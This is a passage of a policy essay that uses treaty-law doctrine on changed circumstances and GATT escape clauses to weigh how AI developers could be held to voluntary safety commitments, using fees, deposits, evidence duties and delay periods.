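Iceland enforced the 50-mile limit anyway. The Court ruled in 1974 that Iceland could not impose the limit on Britain unilaterally, but by 1976 Britain had in effect accepted an Icelandic zone of 200 miles. Iceland had correctly predicted how the law would change, and the judgment did little to delay the expansion of its zone.

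### Hungary and the Danube dams

The fullest test of Article 62 came from a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, to generate electricity, control floods and improve navigation. Hungary came to regard the project as an environmental disaster. It suspended its work at Nagymaros, the downstream site, in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. Czechoslovakia responded with Variant C, a plan to dam the river on its own territory and send most of the water down a canal near Gabčíkovo. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end on 25 May. Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October.

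The treaty had no exit clause, so Hungary had to justify leaving under general international law. It offered five grounds, and the International Court of Justice rejected them all in *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997).

Hungary argued that a state of necessity justified ending the treaty because continuing would cause grave ecological harm. The Court replied that necessity can excuse a state for failing to perform a treaty but can't terminate it. The treaty may lie dormant while the emergency lasts, but the duty to comply resumes afterwards. Necessity therefore works like an escape clause, but Hungary tried to use it as a withdrawal clause.

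Hungary also claimed that performance had become impossible. Article 61 of the Vienna Convention covers the permanent disappearance or destruction of an object indispensable to the treaty, such as an island that sinks. Hungary said that the object here was a joint investment compatible with protecting the environment, and that this had vanished. The judges didn't settle whether such an arrangement could count as an object, because in their view it still existed. They added that if joint operation was no longer possible, this was originally because Hungary hadn't built most of its share. They also noted that states at the Vienna conference had considered counting serious financial difficulties as impossibility and had decided against it.

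Hungary argued that circumstances had changed, citing the end of communism, the project's falling profitability, better ecological knowledge and new environmental law. The Court tested each ground against Article 62. It found that political conditions and the economic system had mattered in 1977 but were not an essential basis of consent, because the treaty was about power, flood control and shipping. The project might have become less profitable, but not enough to transform the parties' obligations. The Court also found that advances in environmental knowledge were not "completely unforeseen", because the treaty contained articles designed to accommodate them.

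Hungary's complaint that Czechoslovakia had broken the treaty failed because Hungary acted too early. The judges held that building Variant C was lawful and that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water, five months after Hungary's notice of termination. They also noted that Hungary had given only six days' notice, and that Czechoslovakia's breach resulted from Hungary's own earlier one. Hungary's last ground, new rules of environmental law, failed because the parties could bring those rules into the project by agreement. By then both states had broken the treaty, but the judges held that this didn't end it. They thought it would set a disturbing precedent to let one side set aside a costly, half-built project because neither had complied.

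Three of these answers depend on Articles 15, 19 and 20 of the treaty, which obliged the two states to protect water quality, nature and fishing by means that they were to settle in a joint plan and could renegotiate. The Court used these articles to show that the project could still be reconciled with ecological needs, that the parties had expected such needs to arise, and that the treaty allowed newer law to be incorporated. A party that has agreed on a method for adapting a promise has a weaker claim to drop it. Drafters of any commitment can therefore use a revision clause both to permit change and to remove the excuse that change was impossible.

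The Hungarian judge Géza Herczegh disputed this point in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Herczegh*. He wrote that the mere presence of the environmental articles proved nothing and that the question was whether the two states had effectively implemented them. The designers had worked with the ecological knowledge of the 1960s and 1970s, and by the time of the dispute even Czechoslovak leaders disowned the plan. President Havel called it a "totalitarian, gigomaniac monument", and his environment minister said that they would never approve it again but couldn't accept cancelling the treaty. Herczegh thought that the dam at Nagymaros endangered wells supplying about two-thirds of Budapest's drinking water, and that this was enough for a state of necessity. He agreed, however, that necessity excuses a breach without ending a treaty.

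He also noticed that people on both sides had cited the work already done as a reason to finish the project. Czechoslovakia's main argument in 1991 was that the project was almost complete, and in early 1989 some Hungarian leaders had sped up construction so that they could make the same argument to their own opponents.

His criticism is persuasive on the adjustment clauses, which required agreement. The majority's own account describes a deadlock in which Hungary wanted work to stop before anyone studied the environmental effects, because building would prejudge the results, and Czechoslovakia refused. A revision clause that needs the consent of whoever gains from delay can exist for years without producing a revision. The Court sent the two states back to negotiate. Slovakia, which had inherited the treaty, asked the Court in 1998 for a further ruling on how to carry out the judgment, but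 dropped the request in 2017 without getting one.

Still, Hungary would have had a stronger case if it had used the articles first, documented the refusals and given reasonable notice. The Court found too little evidence that Czechoslovakia had consistently refused to consult, so it did not have to decide what would follow if one side blocked every adjustment.

### Wine from Kosovo

The International Court of Justice has never accepted a plea of changed circumstances, but the European Union's court has accepted one, in a dispute about customs duty.

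*A. Racke (External relations)*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Communities in 1998, concerned a German importer, Racke, that had stored Kosovan wine in its customs warehouse. Racke expected to pay the reduced duty under a 1980 cooperation agreement between the European Economic Community and Yugoslavia. By the time it released the wine for sale in May 1992, Yugoslavia was breaking up in war and the Community had suspended the agreement's trade concessions. German customs demanded the full rate, and Racke argued that the suspension violated international law.

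The German court that referred the case accepted that war had destroyed the circumstances in which the parties made the agreement. Its difficulty was that the agreement was economic, and the Community's obligation to charge less duty on certain goods seemed much the same as before. The host of the naval base faces a similar difficulty.

The European judges held that the rules on changed circumstances were so complex and imprecise that they would ask only whether the Council, the body of member governments that had suspended the agreement, had made a "manifest error". They found none. They reasoned that peace and working institutions were an essential condition of the agreement, because it aimed at broad cooperation and at Yugoslavia's development. They also said that a state can show its obligations have been transformed without showing that performance is impossible, and that there was no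 point in granting preferences to stimulate trade with a country that was falling apart.

The Community had also skipped the usual procedure. The agreement allowed either side to leave on six months' notice, but the Council suspended it with immediate effect in November 1991. The judges held that the specific steps in Article 65 were not part of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention. They added that the Community had warned in October that it would end the agreement if the warring sides broke a ceasefire.

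Racke is weak evidence that the plea can succeed before a demanding judge. A Community court was reviewing a Community decision by a lenient standard, and Yugoslavia was not there to argue. The Council also had mixed motives. Within weeks it gave similar concessions to Bosnia, Croatia, Macedonia and Slovenia, though at first not for wine. It evidently still saw a use for some trade preferences, and withholding them from Serbia was a penalty for the fighting. The war was nonetheless a fundamental change, but how strictly judges review a claim seems to matter at least as much as the wording of the test.

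There are too few rulings to estimate how often states succeed when they invoke Article 62. The cases that reach a court are also unusual, because a state with an obviously good reason can often get its partners to agree to a change, and a state with an easier exit will use it.

### Leaving by a written clause

A state whose treaty contains a withdrawal clause doesn't have to prove anything about changed circumstances. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, found that the overwhelming majority of such clauses ask for no justification. The typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs naming the treaty and the date. The conditions vary a good deal:

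| Treaty | Notice | Reasons the state must give | Other limit on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X | 3 months | The "extraordinary events" that jeopardise its supreme interests | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Article XV | 6 months | The same | None |
| Ottawa landmine convention, Article 20 | 6 months | A full explanation | If the state is at war when the notice expires, it stays bound until the conflict ends |
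| Geneva Conventions | 1 year | None | A state at war stays bound until peace and the return of protected people |
| Energy Charter Treaty, Article 47 | 1 year | None | Existing investments keep their protection for 20 years |

Treaty withdrawal clauses generally don't mention reasons for leaving. Arms control treaties are the main exception, but the departing state judges its own reasons. Helfer quotes the lawyer Abram Chayes's observation that, under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the withdrawing party alone decides whether events are extraordinary, relate to the treaty's subject and threaten that party's supreme interests.

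The United States used that clause in December 2001 to give notice that it would leave the treaty, which it had made with the Soviet Union to restrict defences against long-range missiles. The notice cited efforts by other states and terrorists to acquire missiles and weapons of mass destruction. The threat had some substance, since North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, but the US government also wanted to build defences that the treaty forbade. Russia called the decision a mistake but acknowledged that the treaty permitted it. The treaty ended six months later without any outside body having examined the US reasons for leaving.

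North Korea showed how a state can avoid serving a full notice period just before it withdraws from a treaty. In March 1993, when inspectors were demanding access to two suspect sites, it gave three months' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It cited American military exercises with South Korea and the inspectors' alleged bias. In June it suspended the notice with one day left to run. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming its withdrawal, effective the next day. Many governments disputed that the days served in 1993 still counted, and the treaty's members have never formally decided whether North Korea is still one of them. It carried out its first nuclear test in 2006. A drafter could prevent this manoeuvre with one sentence requiring a state that suspends its notice to start the period again.

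North Korea had less success in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) explains that Article 56 of the Vienna Convention presumes that states may not leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then only on twelve months' notice. The UN's Human Rights Committee concluded that the drafters had omitted the clause deliberately, since they put one in the Covenant's optional protocol. It added that the rights belonged to the people living in the country, so a government couldn't take them away by leaving. The UN Secretary-General reasoned differently, holding that North Korea would need the consent of every other party.

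The most recent withdrawals are from the Ottawa convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026, each six months after giving notice. All five border Russia, and all cited the increased military threat since its invasion of Ukraine. Outsiders can easily confirm that the threat has grown, which supports reading these exits as honest responses to changed circumstances. But states knew when they renounced landmines that a country afraid of invasion would want them back, so the promise was meant to hold despite that fear.

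The convention's wartime rule is meant to apply under that pressure. It prevented Ukraine, which was already at war, from leaving as its neighbours did. In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention instead. Its foreign ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen the present circumstances when Ukraine joined, an argument that closely follows Article 62. Other parties objected that the convention doesn't allow suspension. The rule therefore bound the country with the most urgent need to leave, while states that only feared a war could withdraw. It also gives any government that expects a war a reason to leave early.

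### How often states leave

Easy exit has not led to mass withdrawal from treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, states had withdrawn from only 191, or 3.5 percent. The withdrawal rate relative to the growing total of ratifications stayed level or fell slightly over fifty years. Still, withdrawal is routine, with a state leaving a multilateral treaty about once every ten days since 1975.

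The withdrawals cluster in a few treaties, which suggests that those agreements turned out badly for many members. They also cluster in older treaties. States had left 14 percent of the treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, and the proportion falls steadily for later periods. Helfer suggests that governments may be using withdrawal to get rid of outdated agreements.

We can't tell from these figures how many exits were honest. The records rarely include a motive, and the reasons Helfer describes in a later chapter vary widely. Three Caribbean states left human rights bodies in the late 1990s after rulings that in effect abolished the death penalty there. The United States quit the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1970s and 1980s to press for changes, then rejoined. Other withdrawals happen automatically when a state joins a newer version of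 the same treaty, and don't reduce any state's commitments. The count also excludes threats to withdraw and withdrawal notices that states retracted before the notices took effect. The low rate of exit could mean that states take their promises seriously, or that they mostly promise what they would have done anyway.

### Obligations that outlast an exit

A state that leaves a treaty stays responsible for violations it committed before the withdrawal took effect, as Helfer (2010) notes in *Exiting Custom*. Some treaties also keep some obligations in force after a state leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investors in energy projects against unfair treatment by the host government. A state can leave on one year's notice, but for twenty years afterwards the sunset clause in Article 47 requires it to protect investments made before it left.

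Italy's withdrawal from the treaty took effect at the start of 2016, and soon afterwards Italy refused the British company Rockhopper permission to develop an oilfield off its coast. Rockhopper could still bring a claim under the treaty in 2017, and it won about €190 million in 2022, although a review committee annulled the award in 2025.

A sunset clause keeps obligations in force after a state withdraws from the treaty, so a government gains little by leaving to avoid a particular liability. This protects investors who committed money for decades relying on the promise, but it equally obstructs governments that want to revise their commitments in good faith. Several European governments left because they believed that the treaty hindered their climate policies, and the old obligations still bind them whether or not they were right.

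*Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a note from the Energy Charter Treaty's own organisation, says that a state using Article 62 against the sunset clause itself may need to show that the circumstances that changed were essential when the states concluded the treaty, that the change was unforeseen and that it radically transforms the obligations. The note cites the Danube ruling on foresight, which is discouraging for a government that wants to plead climate change. States had signed the UN climate convention in 1992, two years before the Energy Charter Treaty, so they could hardly call the problem completely unforeseen.

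### A promise with no court and no counterparty

An AI developer that publishes a safety policy has usually made its promise alone, but some of the questions in Article 62 still apply unchanged. One is whether the developer foresaw the change in circumstances when it made the promise. Another is whether it caused the change, for instance by underfunding the security work it now says can't be finished in time. Anyone can ask these questions about a particular revision, such as those AI companies made in 2026, without being a judge or a party to an agreement.

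The requirement that the old circumstances were an essential basis of consent is harder to apply to a promise a company made alone. In a treaty, the negotiating records and the other side's memory limit what a state can later claim to have assumed. Britain's minutes of the 1960 talks did much to defeat Iceland's argument. A company that acted alone can later claim any assumptions it likes, unless it wrote them down at the time. If a developer publishes, along with its promise, the facts that would make the promise pointless, outsiders can hold it to that list.

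The requirement that a change radically transform a party's obligations probably shouldn't apply to safety commitments. It protects a counterparty who gave something in return for the promise, and nobody gives a developer anything in return for its safety policy. If a developer's engineers discover that a safeguard does nothing, the developer should be able to drop it even if maintaining it is no harder than before. Rivals, employees and legislators may still have relied on the promise. That is a reason to give notice and some protection during a transition, much as a sunset clause protects old investments, but not to keep a useless safeguard forever. During the transition, the developer could, for example, keep the original safeguards on every model it had already trained.

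Under international law, some promises that a state makes alone can bind it. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled on cases that Australia and New Zealand had brought against France over its nuclear tests in the Pacific. It held that French leaders' public statements that atmospheric testing would stop were legally binding, although France had made no agreement with anyone, and that France could not reconsider them arbitrarily. In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, listed factors for deciding whether a state has revoked such a promise arbitrarily: any terms in the promise about revoking it, how far others have relied on it, and how far circumstances have fundamentally changed.

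That list would suit a safety policy well, but the rule binds only states. Article 65 also depends on there being another party who receives the notice, has a right to object and can keep the dispute open until it is settled. When a developer announces a revision, critics can object, but the new text takes effect anyway. Unless a law or contract gives someone that right, the developer decides for itself whether circumstances have changed enough, as the United States did with its missile treaty, but without having to wait six months.

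## Does putting a price on escape separate real need from convenience?

Another way to handle changed circumstances is to let a party out of its promise for a price, as trade law does. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries signed in 1947 and which the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995, governments promise to keep their tariffs, or taxes on imports, below agreed ceilings. Article XIX lets a government temporarily exceed a ceiling to protect an industry that imports are hurting. Originally, the government had to compensate the countries whose exports it restricted or let them raise tariffs in return.

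Putting a price on escape is attractive because nobody has to judge why a party wants to leave. A government will presumably pay if it is in real difficulty, but won't think it worth the money if its promise is merely inconvenient. If this worked for AI developers, a company could pay to be released from a security standard, and outsiders could treat the payment as a sign of real need.

### Neither too cheap nor too expensive

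Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, worked out when a price on escape helps. In their model, two governments repeatedly set tariffs. Each cares about its consumers, its tariff revenue and the profits of its home industry, but the weight it gives to those profits changes unpredictably between periods, for example because a foreign competitor appears or the industry gets better at lobbying. Each government knows how much pressure it faces now, but not how much the other faces or what either will face later.

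The governments face a prisoner's dilemma in each period. Each does best if it protects its own industry while the other keeps its market open, but both are better off with open markets than if both have high tariffs. They can keep their markets open if each knows that a single breach will start a permanent tariff war. This threat deters a breach only while the gain from it is smaller than the value of future cooperation, so the agreement ends if one year is bad enough to make the gain larger.

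Rosendorff and Milner then add an escape clause. A government may breach for one period, pay a penalty and go back to cooperating, and the other side doesn't retaliate. The two governments agree on the size of the penalty at the start, before they know what pressures they will face.

Some invented numbers show how the size matters. Suppose staying in the agreement is worth 18 more to a government than a permanent tariff war, and breaching would gain it 5 in an ordinary year and 30 in a year when a major industry is failing.

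| Penalty for escape | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| No escape clause | Keeps its promise | Breaches, and the agreement ends |
| 3 | Pays and breaches | Pays and breaches |
| 10 | Keeps its promise | Pays, breaches and returns |
| 25 | Keeps its promise | Breaches without paying, and the agreement ends |

A penalty of 3 is so low that the government uses the escape clause every year, and the agreement achieves little. A penalty of 25 is as bad as having no escape clause, because in a bad year the government would rather lose the agreement, which is worth 18 to it. A government will therefore accept a penalty only up to the value of staying in. Rosendorff and Milner show that two identical governments, bargaining in advance, choose the penalty within that limit that makes the agreement most valuable to them.

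Agreements with such a clause last longer, because a severe shock leads to a temporary breach instead of collapse. They are also easier to reach. Governments that care too little about the future to keep a rigid promise can still keep one that lets them escape for a low enough penalty. Both sides also have less reason to hold out for better terms at the start, since either can later get relief from terms that turn out badly.

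In the model, a government pays the penalty without outside enforcement because it wants the other side to keep cooperating. The international body just has to report whether it has paid. This works only if the other side would otherwise retaliate. Rosendorff and Milner also point out that different governments will disagree about how high the penalty should be, and that a government easily captured by special interests will want a low one.

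### Pressures that only the government can see

A trading partner can't easily tell how much pressure a government is under. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, show that an escape clause is therefore worthless if governments can use it without giving anything up. If an agreement caps tariffs at 10 percent in normal times and 20 percent in emergencies, any government that wants to charge more than 10 percent can declare an emergency, and nobody can disprove it. The effective ceiling is then always 20 percent.

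The clause is useful only if a government has to give something up to use it. It could pay its trading partner an amount that rises with the tariff. Bagwell and Staiger prove that if governments care enough about the future, a suitable schedule of payments leads each to choose the tariff that is best for the two of them together.

Another option is to limit repeated use, which rations exits without requiring governments to justify them. A government that uses the higher ceiling in one period must return to the lower one in the next, so a government with a moderate need will wait in case a greater need arises later. Under a similar WTO rule, a government that lifts a safeguard (protection under Article XIX) generally can't reimpose it on the same product for a period as long as the original safeguard lasted. Bagwell and Staiger prove that such a limit makes governments better off under certain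 conditions, including that all levels of pressure are equally likely and that the two ceilings are close together.

The phrase "best for the two of them together" rests on the assumption that an industry's political influence is a genuine need, and this matters for safety. In Bagwell and Staiger's model, the best joint tariff is zero if a government values the profits of firms that compete with imports no more than anyone else's income. If it values those profits one and a half times as much, the best joint tariff is about 0.105, in a market where a tariff of 0.167 would stop trade altogether. The imports are the same in both cases, and only the industry's political influence differs. Treating that influence as a need is reasonable between trading partners who both expect to face a powerful lobby some day.

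### What happened to Article XIX

Article XIX put a price on escape and also tested for need. According to the WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a government that wanted to suspend a trade commitment had to show that unforeseen developments and its own tariff concessions had increased imports, and that those imports caused or threatened serious injury to domestic producers. It also had to notify and consult the affected countries. If they didn't agree, it could still suspend the commitment, but they could then withdraw "substantially equivalent concessions" from it.

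The test was lenient at first. In 1950 and 1951 a working party of GATT members examined Czechoslovakia's complaint that the United States had wrongly raised its tariff on women's fur felt hats. The members agreed that a change in hat fashions was not an unforeseen development, but thought that nobody could have expected this change to affect competition so much. They couldn't tell from the evidence whether the injury to American hat makers was serious, so they gave the United States the benefit of the doubt.

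The price had more effect, though much of it was to push governments toward other exits. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked Article XIX only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, whereas they had used the antidumping rules more than two thousand times since 1970. Those rules allow extra duties on goods that a foreign company sells at an unfairly low price, and a government that uses them owes no compensation. Governments also pressed exporting countries into "voluntary" limits on their sales. The exporters often accepted because they could charge more for the smaller quantity, which partly compensated them. These figures support the prediction that parties use an exit less when it costs more. They also show that putting a price on one exit achieves little when governments can use cheaper ones instead.

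The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, which took effect in 1995, aimed to restore "multilateral control over safeguards". To bring governments back to Article XIX, it banned the voluntary limits and restricted retaliation. Exporting countries can't retaliate for the first three years if imports have risen in absolute terms and the government using the article has followed the rules. In exchange, that government must investigate and publish its findings, and WTO judges can examine whether those findings justify the tariff.

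Bagwell and Staiger saw reason for caution in dropping compensation, because they thought it helped keep governments honest. They allowed that a stronger court might do the same by uncovering the facts directly, but left open whether this was practical. Safeguards remained unpopular at first even after compensation was dropped, as Bown found in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?* (2002). This fits poorly with a theory in which only the price of escape matters, but antidumping duties were still available and the burden of proof had become heavier, so nobody can isolate the effect of dropping compensation.

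Trade scholar Krzysztof Pelc finds that governments largely abandoned compensation as a condition for using escape clauses, and he argues that a duty to demonstrate exceptional circumstances replaced it. In *A Theory of the Design of Flexibility* (2016), he objects that the main existing explanation for how escape clauses work conflicts with countries' domestic reasons for signing trade agreements. Governments sign partly to get help in refusing their own industries. If a government can escape by paying compensation, the most influential industries will get it to pay, and those are the ones it most needed help in refusing. A duty to show evidence lets the government tell a powerful industry that its case doesn't qualify.

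Requiring a party to demonstrate need has its own weakness, because the judgment comes late. In March 2002 the United States imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in November 2003 that the United States had not justified them, and President Bush lifted them the next month, as the European Union was threatening to retaliate. The steel industry had by then received about twenty months of protection, for which the United States owed no compensation. A similar delay would be more serious for a safety commitment, since a developer can train a model and have its weights stolen in less time.

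Governments get most of their flexibility on tariffs without paying or proving anything. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, compared the tariffs that 106 WTO members charged in 2007 with the ceilings they had promised. For 54 percent of products, the tariff was below the ceiling, so the government could raise it to that level at will. Safeguards covered 0.16 percent of products. An AI developer can get the same freedom by promising less than it already does in practice.

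Safeguards have become more common lately. The WTO (2026) reported that its safeguards committee had a record 48 items about such actions on its October agenda. At that meeting, members discussed steel. The European Union's steel safeguard had expired after eight years, the longest the rules allow, and the EU had then changed its underlying tariff promises. Japan complained that the change seemed intended to keep equivalent restrictions in place, and the EU answered that its new measure wasn't a safeguard. Britain, which had also revised its tariff promises after its steel safeguard ended, gave the same answer about its own measure.

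### An exit that costs nothing

The GATT also has an exit with no price, notice period or duty to consult. Article XXI lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" (quoted in *Security Exception in WTO Law*) if the action concerns nuclear materials or arms supplies, or comes during war or another international emergency. The words "it considers" suggest that each government decides for itself whether its action is justified.

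Rosendorff and Milner's model implies that governments would use such a clause constantly, but for about seventy years they showed restraint, probably because each feared that others would follow its example. That fear acted as an informal deterrent, but it depended on every powerful member continuing to value the system.

In 2018 the United States imposed duties of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, arguing that its defence needed healthy metal industries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The “National Security Exception” and the World Trade Organization*, it also argued that WTO judges couldn't examine that claim. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained. According to Raja, they argued that the duties were really safeguards, which would mean that the United States had used the national security exception to avoid the conditions attached to Article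 XIX. In December 2022 four panels ruled against the United States. In China's case, the panel found that the duties were not "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations" (WTO, 2022).

In 2019 another panel accepted such a claim from Russia, which argued that its relations with Ukraine since 2014 amounted to an emergency. This allowed Russia to restrict Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. The panel could confirm from public facts that the emergency existed. But it declined to consider who was responsible for it, so Article XXI has no equivalent of the treaty-law rule that a state can't rely on a change it caused by its own breach.

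The 2022 rulings had little effect. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had been blocking appointments. In 2025 it raised the steel and aluminium duties to 50 percent and used the same national-security law to tax imported cars, copper and timber. In September 2026 it blocked appointments for the hundredth time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

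The US government has also asked the other WTO members to make self-judging official, proposing an agreed interpretation of Article XXI in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026). If a country invoked the article, WTO judges "would not review that invocation" and would only record it, according to the text quoted in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). The WTO's General Council had adopted no reforms by the end of its October meeting, as Law360 reported in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. The American argument has some merit, since few governments would let foreign judges decide whether they are in danger. But a clause on those terms can't separate a country that fears invasion from one that wants to help its steelmakers. An AI developer has the same kind of escape clause if it decides for itself when a rival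 is close enough to release it from a promise.

### What a fee selects for

When escape has a price, the parties that leave are the ones that gain most from leaving. Trading partners often intend this result, because they have agreed to give one another leeway in their worst years. But a safety commitment is meant to hold under pressure, so intense competition alone shouldn't entitle a developer to leave.

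Suppose two developers have promised to maintain the same security standard. The first developer's standard works, but a rival is close behind and the developer would gain 10 by dropping it. The second has discovered that its standard does nothing and would save 4 by dropping it. If each must pay a fee of 6 to revise its promise, the first developer pays and is still 4 better off, while the second would lose 2 by paying, so it keeps a useless standard. The fee stops only the developer with a good reason to revise. Changing the amount doesn't help, because both developers drop their standards if the fee is below 4, only the first does if it is between 4 and 10, and neither does if it is above 10.

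Real developers' gains will vary. Suppose gains from honest updates are spread evenly between 0 and 8, and gains from convenient abandonment between 0 and 20, so the averages are still 4 and 10. A fee of 6 then lets through 25 percent of honest updates and 70 percent of convenient abandonments. That is a pass ratio of about 0.36, which is worse than the ratio of 1 from approving every request. If the two kinds of request were equally common before the fee, only about a quarter of those that went ahead after payment would be honest, so an outsider who saw a company pay should trust its reasons less than before.

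Developers who revise a commitment for honest reasons sometimes gain at least as much as those who revise it for convenience. A developer might find that a required safeguard has opened a security hole, or that its policy blocks a valuable product for no reason. But some honest updates bring the company no financial gain. If it replaces a weak test with a stricter and more expensive one, it pays for a change that benefits the public. A fee on every revision would discourage such changes too, so a sensible fee would exempt revisions that only tighten a commitment.

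People inside one company may also want the same revision for different reasons. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) criticises the usual legal approach for assuming that a government has a single objective. Trade policy comes out of bargaining, and an industry that wants protection from imports often allies with a group that wants cleaner air or better public health. A security engineer who thinks a standard is useless and a sales director who wants an earlier launch can form a similar alliance. The company's willingness to pay reflects their combined gain, so it can't be used to judge whose argument was better.

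A further difficulty is the ceiling on the fee in Rosendorff and Milner's model, since no one will pay more to use an escape clause than they would lose by abandoning the agreement. A country that leaves the WTO loses its guaranteed access to foreign markets, while a developer that drops a voluntary policy loses some reputation and perhaps some staff. If the developer values that loss at 5, it will drop the whole policy rather than pay a fee of 6. A developer acting alone also sets its own fee, and it will prefer a low one, as a government captured by a lobby does. The fee has to go to someone outside the company, or it costs the company nothing.

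### Costs that fall on the dishonest

A cost can separate the two developers if it is larger for the convenient abandoner. Let the honest updater gain g₁ from a revision and bear a cost c₁ in getting it through, and let the abandoner gain g₂ and bear a cost c₂. The honest updater goes ahead if g₁ > c₁, and the abandoner gives up if c₂ > g₂. Both can be true only if

c₂ − c₁ > g₂ − g₁.

The procedure must cost the abandoner more than the honest updater, by a margin greater than the difference between their gains, which is 6 in the example. A flat fee costs both developers the same, so it fails whenever the abandoner has more to gain.

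A duty to produce evidence can meet the condition. The honest updater's engineers already have the test results that showed the standard to be useless, so presenting them might cost it 1. The abandoner has no such results, and building a case that would survive questioning by outside experts might cost it 8. The difference of 7 is enough, but the abandoner would still come out 2 ahead. Adding a flat fee of 2.5 removes that profit and leaves the honest updater with a gain of 0.5. Whenever the condition holds, the designer can set a flat charge or subsidy that lets the honest updater through and stops the abandoner. A flat fee can therefore be useful as an addition to a procedure that already costs the abandoner more.

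A deposit is another way to create unequal costs. Suppose a company that drops a safeguard must hand over 20, and gets it back if independent testers later confirm that the safeguard did nothing. An honest updater that testers would vindicate nine times in ten expects to lose 2 and still gains 2 overall. An abandoner that they would vindicate only two times in ten expects to lose 16 for a gain of 10, so it keeps the safeguard. Delay and public explanation may also burden an insincere developer more than an honest one.

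These arrangements assume that developers know which kind they are. A developer whose judgement has shifted under temptation believes that its standard is useless and that testers will agree. It expects to lose only 2 of its deposit, so it pays, goes ahead, and learns of its mistake when the testers report. Outside experts who examine the evidence before the change takes effect are a better safeguard here than a deposit, because their verdict doesn't depend on what the developer believes about itself.

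Supporters of a flat price can reply that it doesn't need to detect motives. Rosendorff and Milner link escape clauses to the legal theory of efficient breach, under which people should be free to break a contract when breaking it does more good than keeping it, as long as they pay for the damage. If the fee equals the harm that leaving does to others, a developer will leave only when its gain exceeds that harm, whatever its reasons. The fee works on self-deceived developers as well as cynical ones. It also allows an honest developer with a great deal at stake to leave, which a rigid rule would not. This argument is probably right for promises whose breach does limited and measurable harm, such as a deadline for publishing a report.

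The harm from dropping a security standard is very hard to estimate in advance. It could also exceed the company's assets, and a company that would go bankrupt anyway has no reason to care how much more it owes. The harm also differs between the two developers. Dropping a useless standard hurts nobody, so the correct fee is zero, while dropping one that works might do expected harm of 90. Setting the right fee therefore requires finding out whether the standard works, which a flat price was supposed to make unnecessary.

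A designer who can't tell the two cases apart could charge the average harm, which is 45 if they are equally common. Neither developer in the example would pay that. The honest one would lose its saving of 4 and the other its gain of 10, but the public would avoid harm of 90. That is much better than letting both leave freely, though the fee amounts to a ban for these two developers. Only a company that would gain more than 45 would pay to leave, and a developer close to winning a race is more likely to gain that much than one that has found a fault in its security standard.

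## Do delay and public explanation filter out bad reasons for backing down?

Delay and public explanation might separate companies that have honestly changed their minds from those abandoning a commitment for convenience, if they burden the second group more. A flat fee would not, because it is the same for both. A commitment could require a company to publish its reasons for weakening a security standard, or to wait three months before the change takes effect, just as treaties often make states wait before leaving. Researchers have tested versions of both ideas, mostly on gun buyers and voters.

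### A launch advantage that expires

In the earlier example, one developer would gain 10 by dropping a security standard that works, because it could then launch ahead of a rival. The second would save 4 by dropping one that does nothing. Suppose the rival will launch in three months, so the first developer's advantage shrinks steadily to nothing by then, while the second developer's saving builds up evenly over two years.

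If revisions take effect three months after the announcement, the first developer gains nothing by revising. The second loses three months of savings, worth 0.5, and still comes out 3.5 ahead. The delay reduces the first developer's gain by 9.5 more than the second's. That is greater than the difference of 6 between their original gains, so the delay meets the condition for separating them, and nobody has to find out whether either standard worked. The delay has to last about as long as the advantage, because after six weeks the first developer would still have half its lead and would go ahead with the revision.

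Delay can also stop executives who have convinced themselves that a weaker standard is justified. The refundable deposit did not deter them because they expected to get it back. Delay removes the competitive advantage of weakening the standard whatever they believe, and they may judge the standard differently once the rival has launched.

But a wait only separates reasons that last from reasons that don't, and some bad reasons last:

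| Reason for the revision | Gain if it takes effect at once | Gain after three months |
|---|---|---|
| A rival will launch in three months | 10 | 0 |
| The standard does nothing | 4 | 3.5 |
| The standard works but costs a lot for two years | 10 | 8.75 |

The developer in the last row wants to save money on security that works, and it keeps most of that saving despite the delay. Delay therefore works better when fewer convenient motives outlast it. If all honest requests survive the wait, the pass ratio is 4 when three in four convenient ones expire, but about 1.3 when only one in four does.

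The zero in the first row also depends on there being only one race. A developer that asks for a weaker standard today will get it too late for this launch but in time for the next one. It can also give notice before it has any reason to, much as North Korea served most of a notice period years before relying on it.

Delay does the most harm when a correction is urgent. Suppose engineers find that a required monitoring tool gives intruders a way into the company's network. Under a three-month delay rule, they would have to leave the hole open for that long, even though their reason for the change is honest and anyone could verify it.

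### What handgun waiting periods do

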